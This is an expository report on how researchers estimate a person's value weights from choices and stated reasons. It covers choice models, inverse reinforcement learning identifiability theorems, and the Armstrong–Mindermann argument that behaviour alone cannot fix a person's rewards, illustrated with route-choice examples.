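# Estimating a person's value weights from incomplete observation

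## The task and its terms

Estimating a person's value weights means working out, from what the person does and says, how much each of several standards counts in that person's decisions. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is hard, using the example of someone who has installed solar panels. The buyer may have cared about sustainability, saving money, both, or neither, and no one can tell which from the purchase alone. The motive matters to a policy-maker drafting a subsidy, or to a software agent that will advise the same household on its next car, because it bears on what the person will want when prices or options change.

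### Values, weights and rankings

A value is a standard, such as cost-effectiveness or self-determination, that a person uses to judge options. Much of the research takes its idea of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz explains in *Understanding values* (2022) that values apply across situations, that people order them by importance, and that the trade-off among competing values guides action. Honesty, an example from the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), can matter at work, in sport and among friends, whereas an attitude usually concerns one particular object or action.

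Wanting solar panels is therefore a preference between options, not a value, though people often confuse the two. *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes them with an example about privacy. A user tells an AI agent that she prefers choice A to choice B, which is a preference, and that A gives better privacy, which is a claim about the options. From these the agent infers that privacy matters more to her than social recognition, and only this inference is about her values. Two people can care equally about privacy and still choose differently because they disagree about which option protects it.

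*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) notes that researchers represent a person's priorities as either value weights or a value ranking. Value weights are numbers for how much each value counts when the person trades one off against another. A value ranking gives only the order of the values. Liscio and colleagues estimate rankings, which they define so that any two values can be compared, with ties allowed. They concede that a real person may find some values impossible to compare.

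The phrase "value system" has different meanings in the original papers. Liscio and Siebert use it to mean a ranking of values. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it to mean the ordering of options that a person's values produce.

### Three steps of value inference

Estimating one person's priorities is part of a larger task. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri et al., 2023) divides that task into identification (finding the values relevant to a decision), estimation (working out how each person prioritises them) and aggregation (combining many people's priorities into a consensus). This report is about estimation, which provides the input to aggregation and depends on identification. For example, if the list of values omits the look of the landscape,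 an estimator will attribute choices people made for the sake of the landscape to some other value on the list.

Errors in estimating individuals' weights also affect later work that uses the estimates. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026), for example, computes agreements for groups of people from individual estimates that other researchers had drawn from a Dutch energy survey. Aggregating estimates also requires choosing an ethical principle, such as staying close to the majority or minimizing the distance between the consensus and the individual furthest from it. Liscio and colleagues point out that under the second principle, one misreport can shift the result considerably. Presumably one bad estimate can do the same.

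According to *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the three steps do not cover learning how well a given decision serves a given value. This is not trivial, because fairness among colleagues, for example, may mean balanced give and take or an equal division of the workload, and an option can do well on one reading and badly on the other. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn these meanings from experts' comparisons before they estimate anyone's priorities, and they assume that everyone in the domain shares roughly the same meanings.

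### From weights to choices

An alignment score is a number saying how well an option serves one value. In the additive model, an option's worth to a person is the sum, over all the values, of weight times alignment score:

U(a) = w₁A₁(a) + w₂A₂(a) + … + wₘAₘ(a)

Here a is the option, A₁(a) is its score on the first value, and w₁ is the weight the person gives that value. Some studies describe the options more coarsely, using a value-option matrix whose entries are 1 where a value is relevant to an option and 0 where it is not.

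Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate the model with a driver who has two routes. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency (it takes time) and −2.0 on sustainability (it burns fuel in congestion). The highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver with weight 2 on efficiency and 1 on sustainability values the city route at 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6 and the highway at 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4. This driver takes the highway, even though it is slower and efficiency has twice the weight, because the fuel saving is large enough to make up for the lost time.

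If the weight on efficiency rises to 3, the city route scores −7.4 and the highway −7.5, so the driver switches routes. The value ranking stays the same, with efficiency on top both times. An agent that knew only the ranking could not have predicted either trip, which is the practical reason to estimate weights.

Weights are hard to interpret, however, because they depend on the units of the scores. If an analyst records time in minutes instead of hours, every time score becomes sixty times larger, and the weight on efficiency must become sixty times smaller to describe the same driver. Saying that one value is "twice as important" as another is therefore meaningful only once the scales are fixed. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number also doesn't change the order of the options, so researchers often rescale them to sum to one (2 and 1 become 2/3 and 1/3).

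The additive form is also restrictive. It lets enough of one value compensate for a shortage of another, so it poorly describes someone who refuses certain trades whatever they would gain. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call the assumption strict, and they also exclude people who want less of some value. Liscio and colleagues cite a more basic objection, that numerical objective functions are a poor way to represent human values, as a reason for working with rankings.

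People also make mistakes, get distracted, or change their minds. A choice model is the assumed rule that links a person's weights to the choices they make, errors included. The most common one is logistic:

P(a rather than b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[U(a) − U(b)]))

A person chooses the better option more often as the difference in worth grows. The parameter β, which is zero or more, measures how consistently they do so. For the driver with weights 2 and 1, the difference between the routes is 0.2. With β = 0, the driver takes each route half the time. The driver takes the highway 55% of the time with β = 1, 88% with β = 10, and almost always as β grows further.

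When there are more than two options, the probability of each is proportional to exp(βU), and the probabilities sum to one. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) uses this version. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) uses the two-option version, the Bradley–Terry model, which is also the standard model for training chatbots on human comparisons. The paper's formula has no separate β and does not need one, because doubling every weight sharpens the predicted choices exactly as doubling β would.

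The estimator uses the choice model to infer weights from choices. It starts with a belief about which weights are plausible, observes a choice, and shifts belief towards the weights that made that choice likely. If β is 10 and the driver takes the highway, weights of 2 and 1 gave that trip a probability of 88%, while weights of 3 and 1 gave it 27%, so the odds of the first pair against the second slightly more than triple. If the driver never errs, the same trip rules out every pair in which efficiency weighs more than 2⅔ times as much as sustainability. It rules out no other pairs, because even a driver who cares only about fuel would have taken the highway.

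Inverse reinforcement learning is the same task applied to sequences of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program is given a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In the inverse problem, the program is given the behaviour and searches for the reward function. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat a trip as a series of road segments, score each segment on each value, and add up the scores along the way. The driver's weights combine a segment's scores into a single reward, and the learner searches for a reward function that gives the observed trips the highest total reward. In general, many reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well.

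### Four kinds of missing information

An agent nearly always works under partial observation, meaning it sees only some of what produced a choice. Four things can be missing, and they call for different remedies.

A few choices are usually not enough to identify a person's weights, because the options differ in many ways at once. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People would guess that small classes or the liberal arts focus mattered, not that the student likes names that come early in the alphabet. The standard choice model doesn't use this background knowledge and treats every difference as an equally plausible cause. In the researchers' experiments, a language model describes each option with 4,096 numbers, and no one will answer enough questions to estimate that many weights separately.

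**Unseen reasons.** The agent may see a choice but not the reason for it, as with the solar panels. In an example from Liscio and colleagues, a citizen supports a subsidy policy that the agent associates with sustainability. When asked for a motivation, meaning a written reason for the choice, the citizen mentions only economic efficiency. Without that text, the agent would have wrongly attributed the choice to sustainability.

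**Unseen beliefs.** People choose according to what they expect to happen, so an observer who does not know their expectations can misread their aims. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, shows this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters had taken as evidence of a taste for fairness. Manski works out what six types of proposer would do, combining two aims (maximising one's own payoff, or caring equally about both players' payoffs) with three beliefs about which offers responders accept. Four of the six types, two selfish and two fair-minded, offer exactly half, so an even split is compatible with either aim. Of the other two, the selfish proposer expects even tiny offers to succeed half the time and offers a quarter,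 while the fair-minded one thinks the chance of acceptance keeps rising until the offer reaches the whole sum and offers two thirds. Manski proposes asking people to state their expectations as probabilities and combining the answers with their choices.

**Unseen alternatives.** Freedman and colleagues describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack that contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In the worst cases that Freedman and colleagues constructed, a mistake about the available options led the robot to believe the opposite of the truth.

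Collecting more of the same data helps only when the problem is too few observed choices, and only if the new choices pose different trade-offs. If a shopper always overlooks the cheap pack, watching a thousand trips would make the robot more confident in its estimate of the shopper's weights without making the estimate more accurate. Theorists therefore ask whether weights are identifiable, meaning whether enough data would determine them uniquely if the stated assumptions held.

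### Questionnaires and the hybrid setting

A simple approach is to ask people what they value, as psychologists have long done with instruments such as the Schwartz Value Survey and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Critics cited by Liscio and colleagues call such questionnaires incomplete and insensitive to context. A fixed list of general values may omit the one that decides a local dispute, and a person who ordinarily puts freedom above safety may reverse the order during a pandemic. Liscio and colleagues add in their 2023 paper that people often give hypothetical answers that do not match what they actually do.

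Some of this criticism is compatible with the theory behind the questionnaires. Schwartz holds that values apply across situations, but also that a value influences action only when it is relevant in context, and that people are rarely aware of its influence on everyday decisions. So a questionnaire could measure someone's general priorities quite well and still predict poorly how they will vote on an energy plan.

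Liscio, Siebert and their co-workers instead propose a hybrid setting, in which an agent makes the estimates and people supply, check and correct the information. The person chooses among options in a concrete case and explains the choice in writing. The agent uses both to estimate the person's priorities and asks about any inconsistencies. In the sketch by Siebert and colleagues, the agent tells the person its conclusion and asks whether it is correct. In the later version by Liscio and colleagues, the agent asks whether it has interpreted the written reason correctly, and the person corrects any misinterpretation. If the interpretation is correct and the reason does conflict with the choice, the person can reconsider the choice or explain further.

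The questions should be concrete. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Values via Hybrid Intelligence*, suggest asking what motivated a particular action. Their companion paper describes a hypothetical citizen, Amber, who joins an online debate on pandemic rules and whose estimated priorities differ noticeably from the group's. Her agent considers whether the list of values omitted something she cares about, whether the agent misread her behaviour, or whether she disputes that she differs from the others. It may then ask her why she upvoted a specific proposal. Liscio and colleagues think people have to take part in this way because values are often implicit in their thinking, and some people can express them only in concrete situations. If that is right, the conversation may change Amber's priorities as well as record them, which makes it harder to define a correct estimate.

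### What counts as a correct estimate

Nobody can open a person up and read off the weights, so every study needs a stand-in for the truth. Researchers have used four.

- **Known simulated weights.** The researcher programs an artificial person with chosen weights, generates its choices, and checks whether the method recovers the weights or at least reproduces the behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do this with simulated firefighters and simulated drivers. It is the only yardstick that gives direct access to the truth, but the artificial person obeys whatever choice model the researcher wrote, and real people may not.
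- **Outside judges.** Liscio and colleagues had two evaluators read survey participants' choices and written reasons and say which of two values each participant put first. Judges can catch absurd estimates. They also work from the same incomplete evidence as the method, and they can misread it in the same way.
- **Later choices.** Wojtowicz and colleagues fit their model on some of a person's choices and test it on others that they held back. This shows whether an estimate is useful for prediction. It does not show that the weights are right: if the fast routes in a city are also the economical ones, a model that credits everything to speed will predict very well.
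- **The person's own verdict.** The same researchers asked participants which of two inferred profiles they preferred. The person knows things that no observer does, but may also prefer a flattering profile to an accurate one.

An estimate can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, an agent that concludes the solar-panel buyer cares mainly about money might correctly predict the buyer's next three purchases, but the buyer might read the profile and reject it.

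## Proofs about people who choose consistently

Some uncertainty about a person's weights would remain even if the agent made no mistakes. We can isolate it by assuming that the driver from the last section adds up weighted scores, and that the agent knows every score and every route the driver considered. Anything the agent still can't work out is then missing from the choices themselves, so a better algorithm would not help. The next section deals with the harder case of people whose errors follow no known pattern.

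### What each choice rules out

On the driver's trip, the highway scores 0.3 lower than the city route on efficiency and 0.8 higher on sustainability. Let w be the weight on efficiency, so that sustainability gets 1 − w. Then

U(highway) − U(city) = −0.3w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 1.1w

This is positive when w is below 8/11 (about 0.73), the 2⅔-to-1 limit from the last section. If an agent starts by treating every w from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then sees a driver who never errs take the highway, it should still assign a 31% probability to efficiency mattering more to this driver.

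Other trips add other cutoffs. If the faster route gains x on efficiency and loses y on sustainability, the cutoff is at w = y/(x + y). The table is for a driver whose true w is 2/3.

| Trip | Efficiency gain of faster route | Sustainability loss | Cutoff | Driver takes | Remaining range for w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.73 | greener route | 0 to 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | faster route | 0.50 to 0.73 |
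| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.60 | faster route | 0.60 to 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.70 | greener route | 0.60 to 0.70 |

The second trip settles the ranking, and later trips only narrow the range of possible weights. Repeating a trip adds no information, and neither does a trip on which one route is both faster and greener, because every driver would take that route. If the agent could pick trips whose cutoff fell in the middle of the remaining range, each choice would halve the range. Ten choices would shrink it about a thousandfold, but no finite number would shrink it to a single point. With three values, the possible weights form a triangle instead of a line, and each choice cuts the triangle along a straight line.

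A driver who is nearly but not perfectly consistent leaves a wider range for w. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only a stated limit ε on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best available. If the driver never gives up more than 0.1 in worth, the first trip shows that w is at most 0.82 and the second that it is at least 0.40, so the ranking is undetermined again. Kim and colleagues prove that the set of rewards that fit never grows as demonstrations are added, and that it strictly shrinks if a new demonstrator does things that no earlier one did and has a small enough ε. If the agent sets ε too low, however, it may rule out the true weights.

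### Noise and weights

Under the logistic model the driver sometimes takes the worse route, and how often depends on β(0.8 − 1.1w). For weights (2/3, 1/3) and consistency β = 10, this comes to 10 × 0.067 = 0.67, so the driver takes the highway 66% of the time. (The last section's figure for β = 10 was 88%, because the weights there were 2 and 1. Rescaling them to sum to one divides every difference by three.)

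A second driver has equal weights and a β of only 2.67. The highway's advantage is larger for this driver, at 0.25, but 2.67 × 0.25 is also 0.67, so this driver takes the highway 66% of the time too. Observing a million choices between these two routes would measure the 66% very precisely but would not help tell the drivers apart. Every w from 0 to just under 8/11 fits that frequency with some β. For example, a driver who ignores time (w = 0) fits it with a β of 0.83.

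A different trade-off does separate them. On trip 2 from the table, the first driver takes the faster route 84% of the time. The second driver is indifferent and takes it 50% of the time. Over twenty such trips that is about 17 against 10. The agent can now solve for both unknowns, using the logarithm of the odds on each trip:

β(0.8 − 1.1w) = 0.67 and β(w − 0.5) = 1.67

Dividing one equation by the other removes β and gives w = 2/3, and then β = 10.

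The new trade-off has to be clearly different. If the greener route on the second trip lost 0.3 on efficiency and gained 0.75 on sustainability, almost the same terms as before, the two drivers would take it 62% and 65% of the time, and it would take well over a thousand trips to tell them apart. With more values, the agent needs more trade-offs, at least one for each value, and none can be a combination of the others. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove a similar result for learning how well options serve a value. If the score is a weighted sum of p features, comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories recover it exactly, provided each comparison gives the exact degree of preference. They add that real datasets have to be much larger because nobody knows in advance which trajectories to choose.

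Statisticians who model consumer choice call this a problem of scale. SAS's manual page *The BCHOICE Procedure* shows that multiplying all the coefficients and the size of the noise by the same number produces an equivalent model. A coefficient therefore measures a factor's influence relative to everything the model leaves out. Hess and Train (2017) explain that people whose choices depend heavily on outside factors have smaller coefficients on everything in the model. If one driver's coefficients on time and fuel are both half of another's, the first driver may care just as much about time and fuel but also choose routes for the scenery. Ratios between one person's coefficients don't have this problem.

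Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for logistic behaviour a wrong guess at β still leaves the learned ordering of policies correct, where a policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation. The learner compensates by scaling all the rewards up or down. It can't do this if the programmer has fixed β and also forced the weights to sum to one. Under that constraint, an agent that assumed β = 2.67 would infer equal weights from the first driver's 66%. It is safer to let the weights take any size during fitting and rescale them afterwards.

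### Units and correlated values

Weights that sum to one still depend on the units of the scores. If an analyst multiplies every sustainability score by 10, the same driver's weights change from (2/3, 1/3) to (2/3, 1/30), or about (0.95, 0.05) after rescaling to sum to one. The driver still takes the highway, and with β = 7 instead of 10 takes it exactly as often as before. But a profile reporting "95% efficiency" would give a very different impression of the same person.

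The amount of extra fuel the driver will burn to save an hour doesn't change, so reporting that exchange rate avoids the problem. In their road simulation, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead divide each kind of cost by the cost of the most expensive path, which puts the scores on similar scales. The weights then depend on which paths the network contains, so they don't carry over directly to another city.

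The same difficulty arises when an agent has to learn the scores. If experts say only which of two routes is more sustainable, and not by how much, any scale that preserves the order fits their answers, so a weight on that scale means little. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore ask experts how strongly they prefer one route to the other. They show that the learned scores can replace the true ones, whatever the driver's weights, if the scores for every value are multiplied by the same positive factor. Adding a constant to one value's scores doesn't affect this result, because only differences between routes matter.

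Correlated values cause a different problem. Imagine a town where any route that is one point worse on efficiency is also half a point worse on sustainability. If two routes differ by d on efficiency, they differ in worth by

dw + 0.5d(1 − w) = d(0.5 + 0.5w)

A driver who makes no errors takes the faster route whatever w is, so the agent learns nothing about the weights from those choices. If the choices are noisy, the agent can learn only the product β(0.5 + 0.5w). A driver who cares only about fuel and has β = 10 behaves exactly like one who cares only about time and has β = 5, on every trip in town. If a third value such as comfort varied independently, the agent could learn how comfort compares with time and fuel together, but not how the driver divides the remaining weight between time and fuel.

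The division doesn't matter for choosing a route in that town. It matters when the driver buys an electric car, which changes the link between time and fuel, or when the agent tells the driver what it thinks they care about. Real correlations are rarely perfect, so more data can help in principle, but the stronger the correlation, the more data the agent needs.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

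Over sequences of decisions the reasoning is similar, but there can be many more unknowns. The basic theorem comes from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it for an agent that moves among a finite number of states. The observer knows where each action is likely to lead, and also knows the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies the value of reward for each step of delay. R lists the reward for each state. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

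(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_a is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a, P_π is the same table for the policy π, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect starting from each state if it follows π. The inequality therefore requires that taking action a once and then returning to π is never better than following π throughout.

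Each inequality is linear in R, just as each cutoff for the driver was linear in w, so the rewards that fit form a region with flat sides. Amin and Singh give three reasons why this region contains more than one reward:

- A constant reward always fits. An agent that gets the same reward everywhere has no reason to prefer any behaviour, so it might do anything, including what the observer saw.
- Rescaling a reward, or adding the same amount to every state, changes nothing. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) produce the same optimal behaviour in every environment.
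- Two rewards may really differ and still make the same behaviour optimal in the environment where the observer happened to watch.

Amin and Singh regard the choice of scale and starting point as superficial, like the choice to count money in dollars or cents. Watching the agent in other environments can distinguish between rewards that differ in more than these two ways, but it can never rule out the constant reward.

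*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the theorem to tasks with a fixed number of steps. One can build any reward that fits by freely choosing how valuable each state is and how much worse each untaken action is than the action the expert took. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) points out that the ambiguity remains when the observer knows the expert's policy exactly and when the expert is suboptimal to a known degree.

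These theorems allow almost any reward for any state, but estimating value weights involves far fewer unknowns. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count the unknowns for a policy that takes every action with some probability. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, and the policy gives n(k − 1) independent constraints, which leaves n numbers undetermined. In a network of 714 road segments, the size that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulate, 714 numbers would be undetermined. If the agent already knows how each segment scores on three values, only two numbers are unknown at the start, because the weights sum to one.

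Even known scores don't always solve the problem. Suppose one of the driver's values depends on net height climbed. Every route between the same two points climbs the same net height, so no choice among those routes can show how much the driver cares about it.

### What unlimited data leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out which changes to a reward leave each kind of data unchanged. They assume a finite number of states and actions, unlimited data, and a learner with the right model of how the data arise. Rewards may depend on the state, the action and the next state. Most of their results involve three kinds of change.

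**Potential shaping** adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ can assign any number to each state. It is like paying the driver a bonus for reaching a junction, then taking the bonus back when the driver leaves, adjusted for the delay. Along any route, the payments cancel except for a charge at the start, which is the same whichever way the driver goes.

**Redistribution over outcomes** moves reward between the possible results of one action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a driver gets a reward of −1 when a highway is clear and −3 when it is jammed, and each happens half the time. A reward of −2 in both cases gives the same average, so the driver would make the same choices.

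**Optimality-preserving changes** are any changes that leave the same actions best in every state. They allow much more freedom than the other two kinds because they can alter how bad the inferior actions are.

Skalse and colleagues prove that optimal behaviour narrows the reward down only to the set of rewards that make the same actions optimal, even if the person takes each of the best actions some of the time. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give a simple case with three actions, a, b and c. Someone who always picks a has shown that a is best, but not whether b is better than c. If the actions are roads and a closes, the agent can't tell whether to recommend b or c.

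If a person behaves logistically with a known β, their policy determines their rewards up to potential shaping and redistribution. The person sometimes takes inferior actions, and takes the worst ones least often, so the frequencies show how far apart the actions are in value. The same result holds for the related model that Cao and colleagues use, in which the person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. In both models, if the observer has only the person's trips and not the full policy, rewards in places the person could never reach are also undetermined.

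Comparisons can reveal even more about the reward. Suppose a person compares pairs of trajectory fragments, which are stretches of behaviour of any length, and makes logistic errors. Comparisons covering every possible fragment determine the reward completely, except for transitions that can never happen. If the person compares only whole trajectories from a starting state, the data can't determine the rewards for unreachable transitions or distinguish rewards that differ by potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state.

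A person who never makes an error in these comparisons reveals less than one who makes logistic errors, because perfect comparisons give only an order. Suppose the driver prefers a clear highway to the city route, and the city route to a jammed highway. Rewards of −1, −1.5 and −3 fit that order, and so do −1, −1.5 and −1.8. If the highway is jammed half the time, it averages −2 under the first set of rewards, so the driver should take the city route. Under the second set it averages −1.4, so the driver should take the highway. Logistic errors would show the difference, because people confuse options more often when they are close in value. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage relies heavily on the exact form of the errors and on unlimited data, so it is not a reason to prefer careless respondents. Asking people to compare gambles, such as a guaranteed city trip against an even chance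 of a clear or jammed highway, also recovers the relative sizes of the rewards.

### Which ambiguities are harmless

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the agent will use the estimate. The table covers uses in the environment where the learner collected the data, with the same discount factor.

| Data | Enough to find the best policy? | Enough to rank all policies? |
|---|---|---|
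| Optimal behaviour | Yes | Usually not |
| Logistic behaviour | Yes | Yes |
| Logistic comparisons of whole trajectories | Yes | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Not always | Not always |
| Comparisons of gambles over trajectories | Yes | Yes |

An agent that only has to repeat what the driver does well can therefore ignore nearly all of these ambiguities, but one that may have to choose between second-best plans needs the ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that optimal behaviour can't guarantee that ranking, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions. They also distinguish imitating a person from trying to understand what the person wants. In imitation, a false account of the person's motives may do no harm if it leads to the right behaviour. Someone who wants to know their own value weights needs understanding, and the driver in the town with correlated values would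 get an arbitrary answer.

The hardest case is a changed environment. For example, a driver can take the highway, which is jammed half the time, or a city route worth −1.5. Rewards of −1 when the highway is clear and −3 when it is jammed, or −2 in both cases, make the highway worth −2, so the driver takes the city route either way. A new lane then cuts the chance of a jam to 10%. The first pair of rewards now makes the highway worth −1.2, so the driver should switch to it, while the second still makes it worth −2, so the driver should stay on the city route. For any value the highway could have after the change, some pair of rewards gives it that value and fits the old behaviour equally well.

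Skalse and Abate prove this for all three standard models of behaviour: choosing optimally, choosing logistically, and maximising reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. If the probabilities of what follows an action change anywhere, a reward learned from the old behaviour is no longer guaranteed to give the best policy. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. Even when the change is tiny, two rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well can be 1 apart in the new environment, the maximum on Skalse and Abate's 0-to-1 scale of distance between rewards.

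This is a worst case and gives little indication of how large the error would usually be. The result for changed probabilities also depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome of an action. An agent that already knows how a clear run and a jam score on each value can't shift reward between them freely, so it can estimate the person's weights much better. Comparisons of completed trips help similarly, because the person judges the clear run and the jam separately.

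The other remedy is to watch the person in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are typically enough to determine the reward up to an added constant. Their proof requires choices with a known amount of randomness, a reward that depends only on the state and the action, and environments or discount factors that differ sufficiently. If the environments are too similar, the answer is very sensitive to small errors in the data, as with the two trips that separated the drivers. Amin and Singh show that if the agent never errs and an experimenter can design the environments freely, the experimenter can recover the reward, up to scale and an added constant, in a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. Both proofs assume that the reward is the same in every environment, which for a real person means that the value weights don't change with the setting.

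## Proofs about people whose errors and beliefs are unknown

In the last section, the agent knew the rule that turned a driver's weights into choices. With a real driver, it has to guess that rule, and a bad guess can lead to a confident estimate of the wrong weights.

### A mistaken belief about fuel

Suppose a driver believes that the city route scores −1.1 on sustainability, when its true score is −2.0. The highway scores −1.2, so the city route seems better on both values:

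believed U(city) − believed U(highway) = 0.3w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.1 + 0.2w

This is positive for every w from 0 to 1, so all drivers who share the belief take the city route, even one who cares only about fuel. Their choice therefore reveals nothing about their weights. But an agent that uses the true scores will conclude that w is above 8/11, because only a driver with w that high would knowingly take the city route.

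Logistic errors don't help much. If β is 10 and the agent knows it, the agent explains how often the driver takes the city route by choosing an estimate w′ for which 1.1w′ − 0.8 = 0.1 + 0.2w. This estimate is 0.82 for a driver with w = 0 and 1 for a driver with w = 1. The agent therefore reports a strong concern for efficiency whatever the driver's true w, and watching more of these trips makes it more confident.

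The driver's choices on other trips can reveal the error. On trip 2 in the last section's table, a driver who cares only about fuel and has the facts right takes the greener route, which requires a w below 0.5. No single w fits both choices. The agent still can't tell whether the driver is wrong about the city route, dislikes the highway for some other reason, or chose by mistake. Manski's remedy is to ask people what they expect, and here one question about fuel would resolve the ambiguity.

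### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) state the problem in its most general form. They describe a person as a pair of a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's false beliefs, biases and slips. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. The agent in their proofs knows the whole policy, so it can predict what the person will do in every situation, and it tries to infer the pair from it.

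A person's policy doesn't determine their reward if their planner is unknown, because for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs that policy. Watching the person in more environments helps with the ambiguities in the previous section but not with this one, because the planner can be irrational in the new environments too.

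Here are four accounts that fit everything a driver does:

- **The driver wants nothing.** The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces these trips regardless, like a habit.
- **The driver wants exactly these turns.** Each turn the driver makes earns 1, any other turn earns 0, and the planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- **The driver hates exactly these turns.** Each turn the driver makes costs 1, and the planner always picks the worst action.
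- **The driver wants the opposite of what we think.** Start with a sensible account, such as a driver who wants to save time and fuel but sometimes misjudges the traffic. Then reverse both the reward and the planner. This driver wants to waste time and fuel, and is as bad at it as the sensible driver is good at saving them.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. An agent that believed the first would see no point in helping, and one that believed the second would never suggest a better road. An agent that believed the fourth would recommend the slowest, dirtiest route it could find. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the gap between what an agent achieves and the best it could have achieved. Whatever the agent does, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward it can't rule out.

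Research on value weights usually lets the agent assume more about the reward. If the reward must be a weighted sum of known scores, with nonnegative weights that add up to one, the driver can't want nothing, and can't want to waste fuel. The driver also can't prefer particular turns unless the scores happen to reproduce that preference. But these restrictions come from the researcher, not from the driver's behaviour, and they don't determine the weights. A planner that ignores its input produces the same behaviour with w = 0.1 as with w = 0.9.

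A milder version of the ambiguity affects the logistic model itself. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the model's probabilities can come either from someone who always picks the best option but takes account of things the observer can't see, or from someone who gets a bonus for acting unpredictably. If a driver takes the highway 66% of the time, the other trips may be mistakes or days when the driver had to collect a child in town. An agent that switched those trips to the highway would help if they were mistakes, but would get in the way if the driver had a child to collect.

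### Why simplicity does not settle it

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle called Occam's razor. This seems promising here because "wants to save time and fuel" sounds much simpler than a list of every turn the driver makes. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

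Running the planner on the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy. A short addition therefore turns a program for the pair into one for the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Given the policy, a short instruction is enough to build each degenerate pair, for example "give 1 for doing this and 0 for anything else". This makes the degenerate pairs almost as simple as any compatible pair can be. If the simplest compatible pair took a million bits to write down and the extra instructions took 200, each degenerate pair would take at most 1,000,200 bits. The negated pair needs even fewer extra instructions, because the program only has to reverse the planner and the reward.

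This proof depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols, and Occam's razor would then select the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by assumption. They call a language reasonable if the operations that build the degenerate and negated pairs never lengthen a program by more than a small constant c. How small c has to be is a matter of judgement, and defining a reasonable language is an old open problem.

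A gap of at most c also doesn't make two pairs equally probable. The usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so a gap of ten bits makes one pair about a thousand times as probable as the other. The proof doesn't show which has the shorter program, a sensible pair or its negation. The prior might well favour one of them strongly, but the reason would be how the programming language handles minus signs, not anything about the driver.

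To show that the prior would prefer a degenerate pair to the sensible one, Armstrong and Mindermann need a further claim, that the sensible pair is more complex. They offer this as a conjecture, because "sensible" here means agreeing with human judgements about rationality, and nobody has formalised those. Their arguments for it are informal:

- A sensible account has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.
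- Judgements about what is rational differ between cultures and between individuals, and people sometimes change their own after hearing an argument. Picking one account therefore adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain.
- People have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

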